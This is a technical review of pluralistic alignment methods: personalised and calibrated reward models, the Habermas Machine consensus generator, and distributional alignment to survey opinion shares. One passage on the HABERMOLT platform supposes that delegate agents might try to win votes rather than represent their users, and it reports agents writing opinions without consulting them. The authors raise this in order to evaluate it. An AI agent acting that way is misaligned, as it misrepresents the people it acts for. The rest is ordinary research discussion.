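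r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB · R_B(x, y)

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe this design in *LoRe* (short for "low-rank reward modelling"). Barreto and colleagues, who arrived at it independently, call the components reward features. Both methods learn the components from the raters' choices, so nobody has to decide beforehand that people differ over, say, length or formality.

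The method removes the conflict in the earlier example of length and politeness, where every rater liked politeness but the pooled reward penalised it. Each person's formula can fit their own choices if the 60 per cent who like long answers have a positive weight on length, the other 40 per cent have a negative one, and everyone has a positive weight on politeness. Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, but LoRe requires weights that are at least zero and add up to one, so it would need separate components for liking long answers and liking short ones.

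Training fits the components and the raters' weights together, using a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that ties each label to its rater. Adding a new rater requires fitting only that person's weights, with the components held fixed. If the weights are unrestricted, this is ordinary logistic regression with B unknowns, which software solves quickly and reliably.

Bose and colleagues tested how well several methods predict the choices of people who were not in the training data. All the methods used the same internal representations from an existing reward model. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each predicted correctly:

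| Data | Labels per new user | Pooled model | Variational preference learning | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, real participants | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 |
| Reddit summaries, real raters, 100 labels per training rater | 50 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries, real raters, 150 labels per training rater | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
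| PersonalLLM, similar simulated users | 9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 96.1 |

The PersonalLLM figures provide the least evidence about real people, because the simulated users fit LoRe's assumption about people by construction. Each one is a weighted mixture of ten reward models, with weights that add up to one.

The PRISM result is the most striking, with a very large gain of ten percentage points from about four labels per person. It is hard to reconcile with the follow-up study by Kirk and colleagues, in which returning PRISM participants only marginally preferred a personalised model to a pooled one. The two studies used different methods and measured different things, and people may not notice an improvement in conversation even when a model predicts their past choices better. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a gain of that size until someone repeats it with new ratings.

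On the Reddit data, LoRe's advantage over the pooled model shrinks from about six points to about two when each training rater supplies 150 labels instead of 100. Disagreement between raters probably isn't the main source of error there. In the part of the dataset that Halpern and colleagues used, where several people rated each pair, an average of 84 per cent of raters agreed with the majority. A pooled model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore be right about 84 per cent of the time on those pairs, far above the 66.7 per cent that LoRe achieved on its own selection of pairs. Many of the errors may come from misjudging which summary most people would prefer, which personal weights do little to fix.

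### Many raters or many labels

The components can only serve new users if they cover tastes that the training raters didn't all share. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can differ from its error on the whole population. With m raters who each give n labels, and m not too small, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

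V_within measures how much the model's error varies between labels from the same person, and V_between measures how much its average error varies between people. Collecting more labels from the same raters reduces only the V_within term, so even with unlimited labels from ten people, the developers would know little about everyone else. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a different person.

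It is better to recruit many raters than to collect thousands of labels from a small team, but each rater should give a few labels, because one label provides very little information about an individual's weights.

Barreto and colleagues then tested their model on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model wasn't told what the features were. After ten labels from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70 per cent of that user's other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled model to the same ten labels did not improve it, which suggests that the components need to be learned with each rater's labels kept separate. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, received the ten labelled examples in their prompts and did no better than chance. Both date from 2024, and a dislike of adverbs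 is an unusual preference to infer from ten examples, so their results are weak evidence about how well current models would infer the preferences of real people.

The researchers also used the scores to rerank candidate responses. With 30 labels per user, the individual model picked responses that the simulated users liked better than the pooled model's picks, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates, up to 40. Reranking picks the highest-scoring response, so a small improvement in predicting which of two responses a user prefers can matter more when there are more candidates.

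Making a general reward model larger does not make up for a lack of information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular person. In one family of models, the 7-billion-parameter version scored between 66 and 75 per cent across three topics, while the 20-billion-parameter version scored between 63 and 67 per cent. The benchmark's oracle is almost always right, so noisy labels alone do not explain the low scores.

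Because personal weights can be fitted with little data, they also make it possible to update a system as opinions change. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) keeps the components from an initial dataset and fits new weights for people recruited later. Freedman cites a 2025 result by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough to infer a person's weights. But if people start to care about something that no component measures, no choice of weights can express it.

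### When nobody recorded who gave which label

All the methods above need to know something about each rater. Many datasets record only how the votes on each pair divided. For such data, Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward functions and give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. They want the set to be pairwise calibrated, meaning that if 60 per cent of raters prefer response y to response z, the reward functions that score y above z should have a total weight of 0.6. Writing p for the share of raters and p̂ for the total weight, the calibration error is

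average over pairs of (p̂ − p)²

A single reward function always puts one response above the other, so its p̂ is 1 or 0. When raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, its error is at least 0.4², or 0.16. Two functions that order the pair differently, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, can reduce the error to zero. The difficulty is finding functions that match the votes on every pair at once.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of raters. The reason is the same as for opinion polls. If one could pick k raters at random and copy their preferences exactly, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 raters would be enough to keep it to 0.01, however large the population.

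In practice, nobody has the raters' full preferences to copy. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is also intractable in general unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. The method therefore builds the set one function at a time. It trains the first on the vote shares, trains the next on the remaining error, adjusts all the weights, and repeats. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four functions had a lower error on new prompts than any single function could achieve. The gains levelled off at about six functions.

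That comparison counts only which of two responses a reward function ranks higher. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can also represent a 60 per cent preference through the size of the score gap, but reranking ignores that size. Developers can use a calibrated set of reward functions to train several generators with different tendencies, then let users choose between them or use each in proportion to its weight.

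The reward functions in the set don't correspond to actual people. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer C to D. The vote shares don't show whether the same people hold both preferences, so sets of reward functions with different combinations of views can fit the data equally well. A calibrated set can represent a population, but a consensus system can't use it to predict what a particular member of a group would think of a statement.

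Some of the functions may also encode preferences that almost nobody in the population would accept. Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove functions that disagree with the raters unusually often, while limiting the damage to calibration. This test could also remove functions that represent a small minority with consistent but unpopular views, so the choice of threshold affects whose preferences the system represents.

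### Scores that come with a variance

Another option for anonymous labels is to keep one reward model but have it predict how much opinions of a response vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s. The probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is then

Φ((r(y) − r(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²))

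where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A vote near 50–50 can now mean that the responses are about equally good or that people's views of them vary widely.

Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling every mean and standard deviation, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per response, which record whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". Two responses each have a 50 per cent chance of being good, but the first has an 84 per cent chance of being acceptable and the second only 69 per cent. Both then have a mean of 1, and the second is more controversial because its standard deviation is 2 rather than 1.

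The extra labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. With labels from one of these judges, a model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 71.7 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it scored 58.2, below the ordinary model's 59.3. Training on HelpSteer3 instead improved on the ordinary model on both benchmarks, with 83.8 against 79.4 on RewardBench and 61.4 against 60.9 on PPE-P. The ordinary model didn't receive the extra labels, so some of the improvement may come from the information about response quality in those labels rather than from modelling disagreement.

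The variance can be used to choose responses cautiously. Fang and colleagues reranked responses by a low quantile of their predicted scores, which penalises high variance, and a separate reward model gave the chosen responses better scores on average. But a variance, like the score ranges of Siththaranjan and colleagues, doesn't identify who would object, and neither benchmark measures how well the model predicts individuals' judgements.

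### What a short opinion leaves out

Participants in Bakker and colleagues' study had five minutes to write an opinion of between 10 and 200 words. One group considered whether to ban smoking in the home. The second participant wrote that the government had no business imposing such a ban. The third wanted smoking banned everywhere, including in homes, for public health. One of the systems in the study then proposed banning smoking in homes where children are present. The second participant agreed with the proposal and the third disagreed, although their opinions suggested that the second would object and the third would see it as at least a step forward.

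Both reactions could be reasonable, since the second participant may make an exception for children and the third may think that a partial ban doesn't go far enough. But the opinions don't contain that information, so even a better reward model couldn't reliably infer it. A few comparisons from the same person or a follow-up question might help. Tessler and colleagues suggest having the system ask for clarification when the reward model is uncertain about someone's preferences.

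### Unequal errors

An individual reward model can be accurate on average but inaccurate for some people. Tessler and colleagues argue that fairness requires it to be equally accurate for everyone, and compare an unequal model to an election in which some voters get a confusing ballot. They expect problems for people who find it hard to put their views into words, who belong to groups that are rare in the training data, or who write in non-standard English or another language. They base this on known weaknesses of language models and give no accuracy figures for these groups.

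There is direct evidence of inequality between people in the training data and newcomers. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues also tested PAL, which describes each person as a blend of a few prototype raters. PAL predicted 70.8 per cent of new choices by people in its training data but only 59.0 per cent of choices by newcomers, below the pooled model's 61.0. Variational preference learning predicted 64.6 per cent for people in the training data and 58.2 for newcomers. LoRe scored 71.0 for both groups, so such a gap isn't inevitable.

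Filtering the training data may create another inequality. Bakker and colleagues removed about a third of their participants for rating inconsistently, and they filtered their evaluation data in much the same way. Many of those people were probably not paying attention. Others may have had mixed feelings, and a model trained and tested without them could be less accurate for people like them without anyone noticing. The Habermas Machine's training sample had too few people over 65. The system worked as well overall with a representative sample of the British public, but it could still work less well for a small group.

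Unequal accuracy also affects how much influence people have. When a Bradley–Terry model cannot predict with much confidence which of two statements someone prefers, it gives the statements similar scores. Suppose it assigns a 90 per cent probability to one person preferring statement A and a 60 per cent probability to another preferring B. The gaps between the statements' scores are log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for the first person and log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, for the second. If the system averages the scores, six people like the second are needed to outweigh the first, even if they all feel equally strongly. Converting the scores to rankings gives everyone a full vote, but the system would cast the second person's vote the wrong way 40 per cent of the time.

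More representative training data would help, but no reward model will predict everyone perfectly. So Tessler and colleagues also propose showing participants the predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes during the discussion. This would take little time in a group of five. With thousands of participants, the people who checked would probably be the most engaged, and their corrections would make the model more accurate for them than for everyone else.

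## Generators that read every opinion before writing

A reward model can only rank existing statements. In Bakker and colleagues' consensus system, a second fine-tuned version of Chinchilla writes the statements. Its prompt contains the opinions of three to five people, so it can combine one participant's conclusion with another's conditions.

### A jury's report for the model to complete

The original Chinchilla was trained only to continue text, so Bakker and colleagues wrote the prompt as an unfinished document. The first lines describe a citizens' jury, a small panel of ordinary people who discuss public questions, and its task of coming up with consensus opinions. The question and the participants' opinions follow, and the last line introduces the view that the jury reached after a good debate, which the model then writes. The researchers chose this format because they considered the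 reports of real citizens' juries a good template for consensus statements.

Each text in the list has the same label, "Opinion". The model receives no information about the writers' ages, politics or strength of feeling beyond what they wrote.

The researchers first used this prompt without examples, then added three worked examples from earlier sessions, with three, four and five opinions. For fine-tuning they went back to the prompt without examples. They also tried leaving out the sentence about the jury, but training was more reliable and needed less data when the prompt included it.

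The model writes a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 80 per cent. This randomness makes the 16 candidates differ, although the cut-off removes the more unusual continuations.

### How ratings become training examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good statements. Bakker and colleagues found that many of the prompted model's statements were good enough to use, so they didn't hire expert writers. Participants had rated each statement's quality and their agreement with it on seven-point scales, and the researchers trained the generator to imitate the statements with high average quality ratings.

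The first round of data collection produced 1,525 targets. The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on them and had the new model write statements for new participants, which produced another 2,355 targets. They then fine-tuned the original Chinchilla on all 3,880.

The paper gives two quality thresholds. According to the main text, a target needed an average rating of at least 6 ("good quality"). According to the appendix, training targets needed more than 5 ("somewhat good quality"), and only the validation examples, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training, needed more than 6. The appendix is probably right, because it also reports that the researchers tried five thresholds between 4 and 6 and that 5 worked best.

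The filter is designed to select statements for quality, regardless of agreement. Suppose four members of a group support a proposal and one opposes it, and the model writes a good statement for each side and a good compromise. A filter based on average agreement would tend to discard the statement for the opponent's side. After thousands of such decisions, the generator might write 16 versions of the majority view, leaving the reward model little to choose from. Filtering by quality keeps a variety of positions in the training data. Agreement may still affect the filter, since Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that people may call a statement good because they agree with it.

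The researchers also shuffled the opinions before every pass through the training data and each time they sampled a candidate. Language models often treat the start of a prompt differently from the rest. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that summaries of three articles were closest to whichever article came first, using its vocabulary and following its line of argument. The second and third articles had about equal influence. With five opinions and 16 shuffled candidates, each opinion comes first about three times. Any one candidate may still favour the first opinion, but the same participant's opinion doesn't come first in all of them.

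Shuffling the opinions also let the model train for longer on the small dataset before overfitting. Five opinions can appear in 120 orders, so the model rarely saw exactly the same example twice. It began to overfit after about 14 passes through the data in the first round and nearly 10 in the second.

### What the training loss rewards

Write q for the question, o₁ to oₙ for the opinions, and s₁ to s_T for the tokens of a target statement. The standard loss for supervised fine-tuning on that example is

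−Σₜ log p(sₜ | q, o₁, …, oₙ, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the generator gives the target statement a higher probability. It doesn't use agreement ratings or a social welfare function. If everyone in one group endorsed a statement, and four out of five people in another group rejected an equally well-written one, both are targets and the loss treats them alike. The researchers stopped training when the model's perplexity on the validation statements stopped falling. Perplexity is higher when the model gives those statements a lower probability, and it doesn't include agreement either.

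Fine-tuning therefore teaches the generator to write good candidates, and the system selects for group welfare only when it reranks them. Bakker and colleagues raise the same issue when they consider training on statements by human experts. Earlier work on summarisation had found that a model trained on demonstrations can learn to imitate them, including the poor ones, at the expense of the real objective, here group welfare.

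Welfare did influence the training data indirectly. In the second round, participants rated only two of the 16 candidates for each set of opinions, each ranked first by a different welfare function, so every new target had already been selected for high predicted group welfare. The researchers compare their method to expert iteration, in which a system improves by imitating its own best outputs. Since they varied the welfare function at random, the generator shouldn't have learned to favor one definition of what is best for a group. But it may have learned something about what groups accept, even though the loss doesn't measure acceptance.

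### Leaving out one person's opinion

A generator could get high ratings by writing sensible statements that most people in Britain would accept, whatever the group had written. Bakker and colleagues tested for this with evaluation statements that silently left out one or two of a group's five opinions, as some training statements had.

Participants whose opinions the system had used agreed with the statements more than those whose opinions it had left out, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the statements' quality only 0.10 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The excluded participants apparently found the statements about as well written but less close to their own views.

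The effect on a lone dissenter could be larger than the half-point average. On about half the questions in the evaluation, all the participants started on the same side of the issue, and leaving out someone who agrees with the rest of the group probably makes little difference.

However, the test covers the whole system, because the reward model had also reranked the statements. If the reward model also received only the included opinions, it would have ranked candidates that suited those people higher, even if the prompt had no effect on what the generator wrote. The result shows that the final statement depends on the opinions, but not how much of that dependence comes from the generator.

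Even a prompt that includes everyone in the group contains only a short list of texts, which doesn't show how common each view is in the country. If 60 per cent of a population support a policy and the rest oppose it, a random group of five will have more opponents than supporters about 32 per cent of the time. A faithful statement for that group would lean against the policy even though most of the population supports it. This matters if somebody presents the statement as public opinion, but not if the group is deciding for itself.

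### Revision after written critiques

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added a second stage in which participants respond to a draft. A round of discussion with the Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes and has four steps:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion. The machine generates several group statements, and the participants rank them.
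2. The winning statement goes back to the participants, who each write a private critique of it.
3. The generator receives the critiques along with the original opinions and the winning statement, and writes revised candidates. The machine selects among these in the same way as before, and participants rank the results.
4. Participants choose between the initial winner and the revised winner.

According to the LessWrong post *habermas machine*, which draws on the study's supplementary materials, the same generator handles both the opinions and the critiques. The researchers fine-tuned it in three rounds, each with about 5,000 of its own statements, and again required an average quality rating above 5.

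A critique can supply information that an opinion leaves out. In the earlier example about smoking at home, a critique would have let the participant who wanted a total ban explain what was wrong with a partial one.

Participants generally preferred the revised statements, possibly because they had just put effort into improving them. To test this, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Every participant wrote critiques, but the generator saw the critiques for only some of the statements they then ranked. Participants still ranked the statements written with critiques higher than the others, even after the researchers controlled for length.

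The researchers also estimated the minority's influence. They used a language-processing model to turn each text into 768 numbers, then calculated its position on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. They modelled each group statement's position as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's positions. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

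The line is only a rough measure of what people think, because the positions of participants' opinions on it had a correlation of 0.64 with their own ratings of the proposal. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the minority's influence is an average across experiments, so a particular minority may have no influence on its own group's statement.

Participants also never answer one another. The machine is modelled on a mediator who meets each party separately, which removes some social pressure but also prevents people from questioning each other directly. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* criticises this design for confining participation to a private space and limiting people to producing and evaluating opinions.

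### The generator sets the agenda

The reward model and the welfare function can select only from statements the generator has written. If the generator has a 5 per cent chance of including a particular compromise in each candidate, the chance that all 16 candidates omit it is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 per cent. If the chance per candidate is 1 per cent, that figure rises to about 85 per cent. Participants who see only the winning statement can't tell whether the group would have rejected another option or the generator never proposed it.

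The generator can also introduce its own ideas. *habermas machine* describes a session in which a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning initial statement was mostly against it and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. A human mediator might well have done the same, and the group was free to reject the idea.

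At the other extreme, the generator may copy one participant. When Bakker and colleagues asked a group of five whether the government should subsidise house prices, one participant was firmly opposed and the others were in favour, mostly with conditions. The system's statement opened with "We believe that the government should subsidize house prices" and then repeated the third participant's opinion almost word for word. It kept the phrase "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle", although it was supposed to represent all five people. The researchers picked this example at random from the questions that divided a group. The statement may still have been the most acceptable of the 16 candidates, since several other participants also wanted conditions, but it omits the opponent's argument that subsidies weaken the incentive to save.

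In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues treat the choice of candidates as a question of fairness. The Habermas Machine prevented exact duplicates but had no other mechanism to make its candidates diverse or representative. The researchers suggest that the set as a whole should reflect the group's views in proportion, while individual candidates explore different compromises or lean towards one side. They note that this is hard to measure because a good compromise may use a framing that appears in none of the opinions.

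Generating more candidate statements does not necessarily improve the result. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a version of the Habermas Machine built on a small open model showed no clear improvement as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 50. However, language models calculated the welfare scores, and no participants rated the statements.

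In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used balance between two views as one criterion for selecting training examples. They gave the language model Claude 3 Opus pairs of opposing views about whether a public place was safe or welcoming, and asked for suggestions that would suit both people. With a single prompt, the model often concentrated on one view. The researchers then tried prompts that had it extract each side's suggestions first. In one version, they also gave it feedback from a separate model that scored how closely a compromise matched each view in empathic content.

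Four prompting methods each produced four compromises per pair, and the researchers kept the four with the smallest value of

|score_A − score_B|

where the two scores measure the match with each view. The single prompt supplied less than 1 per cent of the compromises they kept, and the method with feedback supplied between 46 and 50 per cent. That comparison favours the feedback method, which used the same scoring model to improve its answers. But participants in a 50-person study also found its compromises the most acceptable. The researchers then used the selected compromises to train two smaller models, which no longer needed the scores when writing.

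Unlike Bakker and colleagues' quality filter, this filter rewards balance. But it doesn't measure whether a compromise is good, because a suggestion that matches both views equally badly also has a difference of zero.

Another option is to write a rule into the prompt for how much emphasis to give each opinion. The prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) has the model count the opinions by stance, then summarise everyone's views while respecting the majority's decision. Participants can read and dispute a written rule, but not a preference hidden in the model's parameters. They would still need to check that the model follows the rule.

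### Longer prompts and larger groups

Bakker and colleagues worked with groups of four or five partly because only a few opinions fit in Chinchilla's prompt. That limit has largely disappeared as context windows, the amounts of text that models can take in at once, have grown. Tessler and colleagues estimate that the largest windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, and they had already noted in their 2024 study that Gemini 1.5 could hold a thousand opinions.

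A model that can read a thousand opinions at once may still not represent them equally. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of opinions from a collection of 3,000 on ten public questions, and found that language models tended to under-represent minority positions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that when any of the tested models summarised a whole debate in one go, how well the summary covered a speaker depended strongly on when that person had spoken.

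Mistakes are also harder to spot when the group is large. Five participants can read all the opinions and see what the statement left out, but few people would read a thousand to check whether the model had invented one. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a system seeking endorsement from a large and varied group might produce short, bland statements.

One proposal is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the tables' statements in ten clusters of ten, and combine the ten results into one. Each step is small enough for people to inspect. The study of parliamentary summaries supports part of this idea, since summarising in stages reduced the bias from speaking order. But information lost at one stage can't be recovered at the next. If one person at every table holds the same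 view and all the table statements omit it, the view will be missing from the input to every later stage, even though a hundred people hold it.

### Agents that propose their own statements

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can join a discussion while the user is away, write an opinion on the user's behalf and read everyone else's. If it judges that an important position is missing, it can add a candidate statement, and no central generator controls the list. Every agent ranks all the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner.

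Discussions have no fixed rounds. When an agent adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the result. The other agents can move the statement up or down later.

An agent that both writes and votes might try to win rather than represent its user. Low and colleagues checked for this by comparing the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten discussions. Two language models judged which of two statements better represented each user, based on the agent's notes and opinion, and scored how actionable each statement was from 1 to 5. The table shows four of the methods, with win rates against a baseline statement that a single model wrote after reading all the opinions.

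| Method | Win rate, GPT judge | Win rate, Claude judge | Actionability, GPT judge | Actionability, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, baseline | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank them | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Agents write and rank candidates | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Letting agents write the candidates didn't make the result less representative, and both judges preferred it to the result from candidates written by a central model. Low and colleagues also conclude that representative statements tend to be less actionable, but the evidence for that is weaker because the Claude judge rated the specific statement almost as representative as the agents' own. No users took part in this evaluation, and the agents' candidates had the advantage of weeks of additions and new rankings.

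Having many agents doesn't guarantee a wide range of ideas either. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum. Opinions based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649, but there were only 33 of them. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes on a user didn't make the agent's opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar. If the agents' shared tendencies shape both the opinions and the candidates, the underlying models still control much of the agenda.

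Users can correct their agent's opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that is most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had revised one.

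## Generators trained to reproduce the spread of opinion

A consensus system turns a group's opinions into one statement, whereas distributional alignment aims to give each answer as often as people do. Wu and Bodhwani write the target as

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y is an answer and g is the group that the generator should match, such as the adults of one country. The right-hand side is the share of the group that gives answer y to question x. Researchers usually estimate this share from a survey, so the target itself has a margin of error.

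Most of the proposed uses are in research. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, want to help pollsters test questions and decide which groups to over-sample before they survey real people. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, imagines a Californian voter who wants to find out, without extensive polling, how the state will vote on a ballot measure.

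With multiple-choice questions, researchers can read off the probability that the model's next token is "A", "B", "C" and so on, so they don't need to ask the model repeatedly.

### Preference collapse

Training against a single reward does not produce these frequencies. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty has a known ideal solution:

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π_start(y) is the probability of response y before training, r(y) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With two responses, and a reward gap that exactly reflects the raters' votes, this becomes

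odds after training = odds before training × (odds among raters)^(1/β)

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and the model starts out giving each answer half the time. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. A smaller β magnifies the majority's lead, which is how 51 per cent of raters became 88 per cent of answers in the earlier example. With no penalty (β = 0), the model always gives A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse, in which the minority's answer disappears even if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

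The starting model can also cause a collapse, and the surviving answer may not be the majority's. If the model in the example begins by giving A 1 per cent of the time, training with β at 1 raises that to only 1.5 per cent, although most raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models and found that the starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is a product with one factor per token, so long responses have tiny probabilities. But these are probabilities of exact texts. A view may be common even if each of its many wordings is rare, so the measurement doesn't directly show how often minority opinions disappear.

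Their remedy is to replace the penalty with a bonus for variety. The model maximises the average of

r(y) − log π(y)

and the ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to e^r(y). In the example, that is 60 per cent for A whatever the starting model did. Applied to all possible texts, the bonus also spreads probability over gibberish, and one of the two models stopped producing natural sentences. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to responses that the starting model considered reasonably likely and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. A measure of the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

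A generator that matches a reward model can still misrepresent how opinion is divided. Suppose half the raters prefer A, half prefer B, and B can be worded in two ways that every rater likes equally. All three texts then have the same reward, so a generator that matches the reward model perfectly produces each a third of the time and expresses B's view in two thirds of its answers. Training the generator directly on the share of raters who hold each view avoids this problem.

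### A loss for shares, and two ways to measure the error

The usual loss for this purpose is cross-entropy. For one question and one group, it is

−Σ P_human(y | x, g) · log P_model(y | x, g)

with the sum running over the possible answers. It is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but there each example normally has one target text. Here the target is a set of shares.

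Researchers then measure how far the trained model is from the population. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which equals the fraction of answers that would have to change. Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer would have to move along the scale. For answers numbered in order, it is

Σ |F_human(i) − F_model(i)|

where F(i) is the share of answers at or below position i. Some studies divide this by the length of the scale.

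The table compares four models with the 50/30/20 split of opinion on car-free streets in the first section's invented city. It numbers the answers 1 to 3 and uses natural logarithms.

| Model's answers (broad / exemptions / no change) | Cross-entropy | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 1.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 70 / 10 / 20 | 1.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
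| 70 / 30 / 0 | infinite | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A perfect match still has a cross-entropy loss of 1.03, because nobody can predict which resident will answer next. The last two models both have 20 per cent of their answers in the wrong place. Wasserstein distance is twice as large for the last model because that model moves the "no change" answers to the opposite end of the scale, while the other only exaggerates support for expansion. Cross-entropy ignores the order of the answers but heavily penalises a model that omits one, so training on it discourages models from dropping minority answers.

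### Training on public opinion surveys

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from two long-running American surveys. For training, they took 3,229 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and calculated what share of each of 22 groups chose each answer. The groups include Democrats, Southerners, people without a high school diploma and Muslims. Each training example consists of a group, a question and the group's answer shares. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those shares and the model's predictions. It differs from cross-entropy only by a constant that doesn't depend on the model, so both have the same best solution.

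The researchers tested the models on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 contentious questions from other waves of the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances, where lower is better. The "prompt only" column shows the best result from telling an untrained model which group to imitate.

| Test questions and model | Equal shares for every answer | Prompt only | After training | Resampled respondents |
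|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, Llama-2-7B | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| OpinionQA, Llama-3-70B | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| General Social Survey, Llama-2-7B | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.033 |
| General Social Survey, Llama-3-70B | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |

The last column is the distance between the full survey and a random resample of its own respondents, which is about as close as any model could be expected to get. Prompting the smaller model was hardly better than assuming that all answers are equally popular. Training helped considerably, but on OpinionQA it closed less than half the gap between prompting and the resampled respondents. More data would help slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as many examples would reduce the distance for a third model, Mistral-7B, from 0.096 to about 0.07.

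A model could improve on this test by learning how Americans answer in general and ignoring the group in the prompt. To check for this, the researchers compared the trained model's predictions for each level of education with the real answers of people at every level. The predictions were generally closer to the answers of people with similar schooling than to those of people with very different schooling, and the real groups' answers follow the same pattern. The untrained model's predictions showed no such pattern. Only two of the six education levels had been in the training data. Predictions also improved for age groups, none of which had been in the training data, and they improved about as much as predictions for the groups that had been.

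Results also depended on the form of the training target. Training only on each group's most popular answer worked worst, as expected, since a model that fits this target perfectly gives the same answer every time. Repeating each answer in proportion to its frequency worked much better, and training on the exact share of the group that chose each answer worked best.

### What else the training changes

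Jo studied how far such training carries over to other topics and tasks by training a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, separately on two kinds of data. The first was a set of 1,506 OpinionQA questions, with 70 per cent used for training and the rest for validation and testing. Unlike in SubPOP, Jo trained the model to match the overall shares of answers and did not name a group.

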